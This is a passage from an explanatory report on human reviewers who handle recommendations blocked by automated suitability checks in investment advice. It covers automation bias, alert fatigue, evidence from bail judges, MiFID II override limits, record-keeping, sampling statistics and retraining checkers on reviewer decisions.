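People also differ in how well they use the extra facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 US bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced a violent charge or whose case had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor of how defendants would behave. In a 2023 version of the study, about 90% of the judges did worse than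 the algorithm when they overrode it. An advice firm could easily have the same mixture of reviewers without knowing which ones are better.

### Automation bias

The second premise fails if reviewers simply adopt an automated output. Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, as when a faulty rule confuses months with years and blocks a suitable savings account, and the reviewer confirms the block. A person may also overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the check flags only the five-year lock-up and the reviewer never thinks about the client's missing income.

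Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of clinical decision support in a 2012 systematic review and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test what makes the problem better or worse. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied three conditions and scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

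- Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures.
- Half saw only correct figures in the first three tables, and the other half saw only wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to their later answers.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus didn't improve accuracy.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes effort. That is accurate, but the effect was small and did not make those participants less accurate overall. Participants who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. They were correct 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted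 for participants' characteristics.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row. They caught 31% of errors that could be recognised only by applying the definitions in the instructions. In one table the figure was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of measuring emissions, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

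This result is discouraging for suitability reviews because software already catches most invalid recommendations, such as a proposal to invest €600,000 when the client has €80,000. The cases left for a reviewer are mainly those that require understanding. For instance, a reviewer has to recognise that investing exactly €50,000 would satisfy the liquidity rule but leave a first-time investor with no reserve. The participants were not professionals, and trained advisers should do better than 31% on their own subject. But a firm that tests its reviewers with obvious mistakes will overestimate how well they catch mistakes that require understanding.

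Beck and colleagues had also surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them good at this work.

### Whether expertise, training or accountability reduces the bias

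Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough to rely on. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still followed many of them. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the table can't show how much of each drop the AI caused.

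The evidence on training is less encouraging. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew heavily on aviation research, concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A recent trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues supports this conclusion. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them then saw advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half saw error-free advice and scored about 85%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop the faulty advice from lowering scores.

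There is stronger evidence for accountability, although its effect depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Automation bias fell when the students expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. For an advice firm, this suggests asking reviewers to explain individual decisions to a colleague. Making them accountable for the number of cases they close would direct their effort away from accuracy.

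In a field experiment, Paravisini and Schoar worked with a Colombian bank whose credit committees decided on loans to small businesses, and randomly varied whether a committee received a computer-generated credit score. The scores made the committees more productive and the lending more profitable. Committees also worked harder when they expected a score but had not yet seen it. Since they had no new information at that point, Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the scores gave committees a stronger incentive to use the information they already had.

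That effect of automation is helpful, and almost the opposite of automation bias. A committee that knows a score is coming has a reason to read the application properly first, because the score may soon show that a decision was careless. This effect fits well with showing reviewers the client's facts before the proposal. The small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered had no such effect, perhaps because most participants had little chance of winning it, or because the difficult tables were too hard for them regardless of effort.

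### Whether reviewers are more accurate than the check

It is difficult to compare a human's accuracy with a machine's when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Likewise, an advice firm never finds out how a client would have fared with a fund it refused to sell her.

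Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly avoided this problem with a field trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. A risk assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, and the researchers randomized whether the judge saw it.

To illustrate the method, suppose each group has 100 defendants. Let *A* be the number in each group who would return to court if released. *A* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random.

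Suppose the judge, without the recommendation, releases 75 people, of whom 63 return and 12 don't. The other *A* − 63 people who would have returned received bail unnecessarily. The number of mistakes is

12 + (*A* − 63) = *A* − 51

With the recommendation, suppose the judge releases 74 people, of whom 63 return and 11 don't. The number of mistakes is

11 + (*A* − 63) = *A* − 52

The recommendation has prevented one mistake per 100 cases, whatever *A* is, so the researchers can measure the difference between the two groups without knowing how many mistakes either group made.

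In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between decisions made with and without the tool's recommendation in mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Seeing the recommendation reduced the share of cases in which the judge's decision differed from it from 30.1% to 24.5%. The tool was harsher than the judge in most of the disagreements, and the researchers estimate that following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decisions to the judge. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

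The judge therefore seems to have been right to resist, and in this court a human was better than the available software. The results come from interim data, which the researchers present as an illustration of their method. The design may also be flawed, because the same judge handled cases with and without recommendations, and what the judge learned from the recommendations could have affected decisions made without them. An earlier analysis found no sign of this, but may have had too few cases to detect it.

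According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges in other courts released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jailing low-risk people who faced a serious one. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

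A second model, trained to predict what the judges would decide, made better decisions than the judges themselves, plausibly because it learned their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency. Similarly, a reviewer of advice can have sound principles and still make poor decisions by applying them unevenly.

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the software. The Dane County tool adds up points for nine factors, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues built a much more flexible model. A reviewer might well do better than a crude suitability rule but worse than a carefully tested one. None of the court studies establishes the third premise in the form an advice firm needs, because they cover whole caseloads rather than only the cases that fail a check.

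Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that judges rely too much on algorithms, which judges often override. In Virginia, a risk tool's influence on sentencing fell over time. But independence doesn't guarantee good decisions, and the judges' departures from that tool led to longer sentences for Black defendants. A reviewer who ignores the firm's check can bring back the kind of inconsistency the firm introduced it to remove.

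### Medication alerts and alert fatigue

Medicine has the longest record of how people respond to failed checks, because prescribing software has warned doctors about dangerous orders for decades. In a 2006 systematic review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2020 and reported almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

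Overriding an alert is often the right decision. A warning that two drugs interact may be irrelevant if the patient has safely taken them together for years. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Three US studies show why the range is so wide.

| Study | Setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
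|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues (2014) | Outpatient care | 53% | 53% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2018) | Hospital wards | 73% | About 60% |
| Wong and colleagues (2018) | Intensive care | Not measured | 82% |

In the outpatient study, doctors rightly dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25. The same 53% override rate could come from excellent doctors with a poor alert system or from poor doctors with an excellent one, so a firm can't judge its reviewers by how often they release blocked recommendations.

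How often doctors were right to override an alert depended heavily on its type. In the 2018 hospital study, 96.5% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, many presumably because the recorded allergy was old, mild or mistaken. Only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert suggested a different drug because of poor kidney function. The doctors needed to pay more attention to the kidney alerts, and the hospital needed to correct the allergy alerts.

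Wong and colleagues also found that inappropriate overrides in intensive care resulted in 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing many of them, particularly when most are irrelevant. It is partly a reasonable way to save time. Suppose a doctor receives 50 alerts a day, three of which matter, and needs 30 seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all takes 25 minutes, or more than eight minutes for each alert that matters. A doctor with patients waiting will start dismissing alerts after reading only the title, and will eventually dismiss one that matters.

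Ancker and colleagues (2017) used data from 112 primary care clinicians to test whether clinicians disregard alerts because they have too much information to process or because they gradually stop noticing familiar ones. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same visit. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders for the same patient rose. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time, so simple familiarity was not the main cause.

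Removing repeat cases would therefore help an advice firm. If the system blocks four proposals for one client because of the same lock-up problem, the reviewer should receive a single case. Four separate cases would take longer to review, and the reviewer would pay less attention to the fourth. The fourth premise also involves time, since a reviewer with only two minutes per case can't make good use of the authority to release a recommendation.

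### How reviewers change with experience

Most experiments observe people for an hour or less, but a reviewer may work with the same checker for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They separate the effect of assistance into parts:

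*τ* = *δ* + *Δ*

Here *δ* is the effect of assistance on someone receiving it for the first time, *Δ* is the further change as they get used to it, and *τ* is the total effect after long use. Suppose a checker's warnings initially help reviewers make eight more correct decisions per 100 cases, so *δ* is 8. After six months of mostly needless warnings, the reviewers read them less carefully, and *Δ* is −10. The total effect is then −2, so the firm would be better off without the warnings, even though a one-day trial would have shown a benefit.

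The change *Δ* can also be positive, which happens if reviewers learn which warnings to trust. They are more likely to learn this if they find out how their cases turned out, but reviewers of investment advice may wait years for that information.

Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect as the difference in performance between someone who loses assistance after long use and someone who never had it. There is some evidence that it can be negative. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. A few months after their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in about 22% of examinations done without it, down from about 28% before. Other changes over the same months might explain some of the decline. If the loss of skill is real, it weakens the argument for review over the long term, because a reviewer who has relied on the checker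 for years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

### When the generator and the checker disagree

In most of these studies, people receive one automated output and either follow it or don't. A failed check gives the reviewer two conflicting outputs, as with the €60,000 fund. The reviewer can defer to the generator by releasing the fund, or to the checker by confirming the block without examining it. Either choice overrides one program and agrees with the other, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the reviewer thought about the case.

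Nor does their overall accuracy. With the invented error rates used earlier for retries, about 80 of every 100 proposals that fail on the first attempt are unsuitable. Compare three reviewers who each handle 100 of them:

| Reviewer | Unsuitable proposals stopped, out of 80 | Suitable proposals released, out of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every block | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Releases every proposal | 0 | 20 | 20 |
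| Examines each case | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The reviewer who confirms every block without opening a file is right 80% of the time, but 20 clients lose a suitable recommendation and the firm pays for reviews that change nothing. A manager who looked only at accuracy would still consider this reviewer fairly competent. The third reviewer is clearly more useful to those clients, but also releases four unsuitable proposals. At the costs used earlier to decide when to escalate, the harm from those four would outweigh the benefit of the 14 suitable releases.

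Reviewers probably favor their own proposals and whichever choice takes less work. Doctors who override a medication alert are defending their own order, and one click usually lets them continue. An investment reviewer has less reason to defend a proposal they didn't write, so the high override rates in medicine are a poor guide to how often the reviewer would release a fund.

Reviewers can also approve software's decisions without checking them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the US health insurer Cigna flagged claims when a test or procedure didn't match its list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to examine a claim. Signing took almost no work, whereas disagreeing with the software would have meant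 opening the patient's file. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment for care that patients had already received.

An advice firm can create the same imbalance by accident. If reviewers must write a justification to release a recommendation but need only click to confirm a block, they have a reason to confirm. Beck and colleagues measured a small effect, but their participants only had to type a number. Having to write a paragraph that a compliance officer might later criticise is a much greater deterrent.

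The conflict may make reviewers more alert, since they know that one of the two programs must be wrong. People in the wildlife photograph experiment did slightly better when they were told that the AI had deferred, which fits this idea. But a reviewer might also resolve the conflict with a general rule, such as trusting the checker because it is there for safety. None of the studies described here tested people on two automated outputs that disagreed, so the size of automation bias in this situation is unknown.

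The findings about understanding should carry over better than those about trust. A reviewer who doesn't know why a lock-up matters will struggle with the invented client's case whichever program they tend to believe. Their mistakes will also be harder to notice than those of a reviewer who trusts one program too much, because the mistakes won't consistently favour either program.

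## What the reviewer may decide, and how the process is recorded and tested

Once the reviewer has read the invented client's file and telephoned her, the case can end in five ways.

| Outcome | When it is right | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the block | The facts are correct and the product doesn't fit them | The client gets a refusal with the reason |
| Amend the recommendation | A different amount or product would fit | The amended version goes through every check again |
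| Correct the profile | A fact was missing or wrong, and there is evidence for the right one | The system makes a new assessment |
| Find the rule wrong | The rule gave the wrong answer on correct facts | The rule's owner corrects it and reruns the cases it affected |
| Suspend the service | The same fault is probably producing unsuitable advice for other clients | The firm stops the affected advice until it has fixed the fault |

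An amended recommendation needs checking again because reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who swaps the five-year fund for a cheaper one may not notice that the cheaper fund has a three-year lock-up.

Reviewers should be able to report a faulty rule and stop it from releasing more advice, but not rewrite it while working on a case. If a reviewer quietly changed "18 months" to "24 months" to help one client, the untested limit would apply to every client.

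A confirmed block must also stop the sale. Jarmak notes that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action. A firm can test for this by rejecting a dummy proposal and then trying to buy the same fund through its app and its branches.

### Which checks a reviewer can override

A reviewer may decide that a check reached the wrong answer, but not that a client should have an unsuitable investment anyway. This limit comes from Article 54(10) of the MiFID II Delegated Regulation, as amended by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021). A firm must not recommend anything, or trade on a client's behalf, if none of its services or products suit the client. ESMA applies this to each product, so a firm can't recommend one that fails to meet the client's profile, apart from sustainability preferences. Neither a manager's signature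 nor the client's consent changes that.

| Failed check | Can the reviewer override it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the product exists and the amounts add up | No, the system must correct the output first |
| Whether the law lets this client buy the product | No |
| A rule on liquidity, experience or capacity for loss | Only if the rule misread the facts or doesn't fit the case, and the reviewer can explain why the product is suitable |
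| A statistical score or a language model's verdict | Yes, with reasons, because neither one defines suitability |
| A limit the firm set for itself, such as 10% of a portfolio in one issuer | Yes, if the firm's policy allows exceptions and the result is still suitable |
| Sustainability preferences | No, but the client can adapt them for this purchase |

Doctors have more freedom than reviewers of investment advice. A doctor who sees a warning about combining two drugs may judge that the patient needs both and order extra blood tests. The doctor can weigh the risk against the benefit, whereas investment advice may legally be given only if it is suitable.

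The exception for sustainability is narrow. Suppose the client wants at least 60% of her money in sustainable investments, and the best fund that otherwise suits her has 40%. She may lower her minimum to 40% for this purchase, and the firm must record her decision and her reasons. Her profile keeps the 60% minimum, so the next search uses it. ESMA also says the firm may tell her about the sustainable products it offers only after she has said she wants to adapt her preference, which makes it harder to steer her towards those products.

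She can't adapt her need for €30,000 in March 2028 in the same way. Accepting a less sustainable fund means giving up something she wanted, but she would still have to pay for the expense if she accepted a five-year lock-up. If the date of the expense really changes, the firm should correct the profile.

A client can sometimes buy the product against the firm's advice. ESMA's published answer *Suitability and appropriateness* (2016) calls such people "insistent clients". If the product is complex, the firm must then apply the appropriateness test, which covers only the client's knowledge and experience. If the product is simple, the firm may carry out the order without that test. Either way, the firm must tell the client clearly that the purchase is unsuitable, explain the risks, and keep records that show whose idea it was. The purchase isn't the client's own idea if she is responding to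 a personalised message meant to interest her in that product.

The invented client has never heard of the blocked fund, so if she "insists" on buying it an hour after the reviewer's call, the reviewer most likely mentioned it. Firms may refuse such orders altogether where national law allows, and ESMA suggests this particularly for firms that sell their own products.

Exceptions like these can undo a good check. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Common Supervisory Action on MiFID II Suitability Requirements* (2021), a letter to the heads of investment firms, describes inspections of firms that had carried out 97% of the suitability assessments made in 2019. Firms told the inspectors that they allowed exceptions only when the client asked, but their records didn't support this. Some let clients "opt up" to a higher risk profile than the firm had determined, with little or no management approval.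 The weak practices the inspectors listed included overriding blocks on accounts without proper sign-off. The letter required every firm that permits exceptions to review each exception. It doesn't give the number of clients affected.

Article 54 may change. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) asks ESMA to advise by 1 October 2027 on whether to amend Articles 52 to 58 of the Delegated Regulation. A firm should therefore record which version of a rule it applied to each case.

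### The client's other €40,000

During the call, the client mentions that she has another €40,000 in a deposit at a different bank. The firm's questionnaire had asked how much she wanted to invest, and she hadn't thought of that money as part of it. If she is right, the sum changes:

€120,000 − €60,000 = €60,000 still available

That is twice what she needs in March 2028, so the liquidity rule would pass the €60,000 proposal. The reviewer still shouldn't release it, because the block was correct on the facts the firm had and the generator chose the fund using an incomplete profile. A new assessment can take all her savings into account, and it will also include the check on capacity for loss once the reviewer has asked about her income, pension and debts.

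Before that, the firm needs to know what the €40,000 consists of. For illiquid products, ESMA's list of information a firm may need includes the terms of a client's assets, her access to them, and any loans or restrictions attached.

| What the other bank's statement shows | Available by March 2028 if she buys the fund | Liquidity rule |
|---|---|---|
| An instant-access account in her name | €60,000 | Passes |
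| A joint account, of which half is hers | €40,000 | Passes, with €10,000 left after the expense |
| A fixed term that ends in September 2029 | €20,000 | Blocks |
| Money she moved out of the €80,000 on 5 September | €20,000 | Blocks |

The last row is easy to miss. The firm's statement for the €80,000 is dated 31 August. If she then moved half of it, both statements would be genuine and the firm would count €40,000 twice. Asking for two statements from the same day prevents this.

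ESMA requires firms to take "reasonable steps" to check what clients say but doesn't specify a document. If a client wants to put €60,000 into a fund she can't sell for five years, a dated statement showing the owner, balance and terms seems the least a firm should accept. Her word might be enough if she were putting €1,000 into a fund she could sell the next day.

A colleague with nothing to gain from the sale should then take a second look, because the profile changed just after a block and just before a possible purchase, a pattern that ESMA asks firms to watch for. In its published answer, ESMA treats it as clearly incorrect for a firm to raise a client's profile without a real change in her situation. Here the money may be real, but the process is still one-sided if the reviewer asks "Do you have any other savings?" and never asks about debts, because the answers can only give reasons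 to release. The colleague should check that the call covered both savings and debts.

Suppose the statement shows an instant-access account in her name, she has no debts, and her pension covers her bills. The count of failed checks can start again, since the earlier failure came from an incorrect profile. But she also said she would sell after a large loss, and nobody can sell this fund early. After talking it through, she rates her risk tolerance at 3. ESMA expects the firm to tell her that her profile has become more cautious and that fewer products may now suit her. The next proposal may well leave out the original fund, even though her finances would now allow the lock-up.

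### Records, staff and suspension

ESMA wants firms to keep records that let them reconstruct why they gave a piece of advice, even if the client never acted on it, and that help them detect mis-selling. The records should include any change to the client's risk profile, the types of product that fitted it and the reasons. ESMA's list concentrates on advice and investments and doesn't mention blocked proposals. A firm should keep those too, because without the first proposal nobody could tell that €40,000 had appeared in the client's profile a day after a block.

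For this client, the record would hold both versions of the profile, the two bank statements, the version of the liquidity rule, the reviewer's view before and after seeing the proposal, and the name of the colleague who checked the change. A simple test of the record is to give it to someone who has never seen the case and ask them to explain the outcome. The Irish inspectors found firms that couldn't show how they had used the information they had collected.

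ESMA also requires people who help define an automated tool to understand the rationale, risks and rules behind its algorithms, and to be able to review the advice it generates. Other staff involved in assessing suitability need the knowledge their role requires, even if they never meet a client. A reviewer should be able to work out by hand that the client would be €10,000 short before deciding whether the rule was wrong.

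The algorithms need regular testing even when clients deal only with human advisers. Besides documents and test cases, ESMA asks firms to protect the algorithms against unauthorised changes, update them when markets or laws change, and confirm through internal sign-off that all this has been done. It also expects a firm to be able to suspend advice if an error is likely to make the advice unsuitable or unlawful. According to Conventus Law (2016), Australia's regulator had similar expectations for digital advice and wanted firms to keep the design documents for seven years.

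The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Design of Algorithm* (2019) requires firms to be able to suspend advice when they find a harmful error or when a client gives two or more conflicting answers to risk questions. Under that rule, the invented client's advice would have stopped as soon as her reply contradicted her 8, whereas ESMA tells firms to contact the client and resolve the contradiction.

How much of the service to suspend depends on whether the faulty rule is too strict or too lenient. If it is too strict, clients wait for advice they should have had, and correcting the rule quickly is usually enough. If it is too lenient, more clients receive unsuitable advice every hour. For example, if the liquidity rule passes any fund with no recorded lock-up, the firm should stop recommending those funds at once but can leave the rest of the service running. After the repair, it has to rerun the corrected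 rule on every recommendation released since the fault began and contact the affected clients.

### Measuring the process

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Unsuitable recommendations released without review | Escalated cases contain none of them |
| Needless escalations | Cases the system could safely have settled alone | A firm can reduce them by escalating less of everything |
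| Wrong overrides | Unsuitable recommendations that reviewers released | Reviewers who release nothing have a perfect record |
| Delay | Time from the failed check to the client's answer | An average hides the longest waits |
| Client outcomes | Whether clients could meet the needs they described | Markets can reward bad advice and punish good advice |

A firm should balance its count of wrong overrides with a count of the suitable recommendations that reviewers blocked. Both counts require a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the first decision.

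Simple agreement between two reviewers overstates how much they share. Jarmak gives an example with 100 items in which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and disagree on the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but because each passes 90 of the items, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both graders pass everything, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Kappa would also be undefined for two reviewers who confirm every block without opening the file.

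An average delay can hide a long wait. If nine clients wait one day and another waits 41, the average is five days, although no client waited five days. The longest waits should therefore be reported separately. Delay should be measured from when the check fails, since a case may spend most of its time waiting for a reviewer to open it.

Returns are a poor measure of client outcomes. Even if the original fund rose by 30%, the advice would have been unsuitable for a client who had to borrow to cover her expense. A better measure for this client is whether she had her €30,000 in March 2028 without borrowing or selling at a loss. The firm would have to wait 18 months to find out, so it also needs faster measures.

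### Why a firm must sample released recommendations

Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which produces 10,000 recommendations a month and blocks 300, escalates all 300, and experts later find that 240 of them were unsuitable. The firm can use that result to estimate how often the check raises false alarms, but not how many unsuitable recommendations it missed among the other 9,700.

| Unsuitable share of released recommendations | Unsuitable recommendations released | Share of all unsuitable ones that the check caught |
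|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | 96% |
| 1% | 97 | 71% |
| 5% | 485 | 33% |

The 300 escalated files would look the same in all three rows. Reading them more carefully wouldn't help, so someone also has to review a random sample of released recommendations.

Suppose reviewers examine 300 of these and find nothing unsuitable. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all 300 are suitable is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

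(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A rate above 1% would therefore produce a sample of 300 with no unsuitable recommendations less than one time in 20. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper bound.) But 1% of 9,700 is 97 clients a month, so the check could still be missing more than a quarter of unsuitable advice. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a clean sample of about 3,000. At 12 minutes each, that is 600 hours instead of 60, though a firm could spread the work over several months if the system doesn't change during that time. If the 300 include one unsuitable recommendation, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

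The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsuitable recommendation. The online workers checking greenhouse gas figures caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding. If reviewers did no better, the 1% bound would become about 3.2%. Mixing the sampled cases with the blocked ones, without telling reviewers which is which, helps keep them from relaxing over proposals that have already passed.

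Random samples contain few dangerous cases. In another of Jarmak's examples, a workload has 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A stratified sample, which draws more heavily on the rare groups, gives more information about them, but the firm must then reweight the results.

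For example, suppose 500 of the 9,700 released recommendations involve a lock-up. The firm samples 150 of these and 150 of the others, and finds six unsuitable ones, all with lock-ups. The raw rate is 6 out of 300, or 2%. The reweighted estimate is 4% of the 500 lock-up recommendations, which is 20, or about 0.2% of everything released. This estimate is uncertain because, even with no problems found in the sample of 150, up to about 2% of the other 9,200 recommendations could be unsuitable, or about 180 more.

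Bahrain requires firms to test a sample after the transaction, but for products that clients can't sell, it makes sense to review the sample before release, when correcting a mistake causes only a short delay.

### Retraining the checker on reviewers' decisions

Every decision a reviewer makes is also a labelled example, and a firm will want to use thousands of them to improve a statistical score or a language-model judge. The model trained on bail judges' decisions suggests this can work. Training on many decisions tends to average out day-to-day inconsistencies, but it doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers share.

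The reviewer who examined 100 blocked proposals released 14 correctly and four wrongly. A training set built from those decisions would label all 18 as suitable, although 22% of them are not. If the four have nothing in common, the errors may have little effect on the retrained checker. But if reviewers tend to approve proposals that leave a first-time investor with exactly the money for her planned expense and no reserve, the checker will learn to pass such proposals. They will then reach clients without review, so no reviewer will be able to catch the mistake.

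If reviewers confirm nearly every block because they trust the checker, their labels mostly repeat its verdicts, and retraining on them also reinforces its wrong blocks. The view a reviewer records before seeing the verdict is a more independent label. Reviewers also see mainly blocked cases, so their decisions provide little information about the kinds of proposal the checker wrongly passes. The random sample of released recommendations fills that gap, provided the firm weights it to reflect how common such cases are.

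The invented client's case could also mislead the checker. Suppose she had kept her high risk rating and a reviewer had approved the five-year fund after the firm verified the €40,000. A log that omitted the profile change would show a blocked proposal that was later released, which looks like a false alarm. A checker trained on that log would learn to pass a lock-up that leaves €20,000 for a €30,000 expense. Both decisions were right for the profile at the time, so the firm must store each one with the facts that applied then, and record "profile corrected" separately from "rule wrong".

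Before a retrained checker goes live, the firm should run it alongside the old one on cases that experts have labelled and that neither version has trained on. It should compare both the total gains and losses and which clients bear the losses. Suppose the new version blocks 50 fewer suitable proposals per 10,000 but passes five more unsuitable ones. With the values used earlier for escalation, €800 for suitable advice and €5,000 for a mistake, clients would gain €40,000 and lose €25,000, a net gain of €15,000. But if all five unsuitable proposals go to first-time investors about to retire, the €5,000 average probably understates their losses, and the firm should keep the old version until it has fixed the problem.
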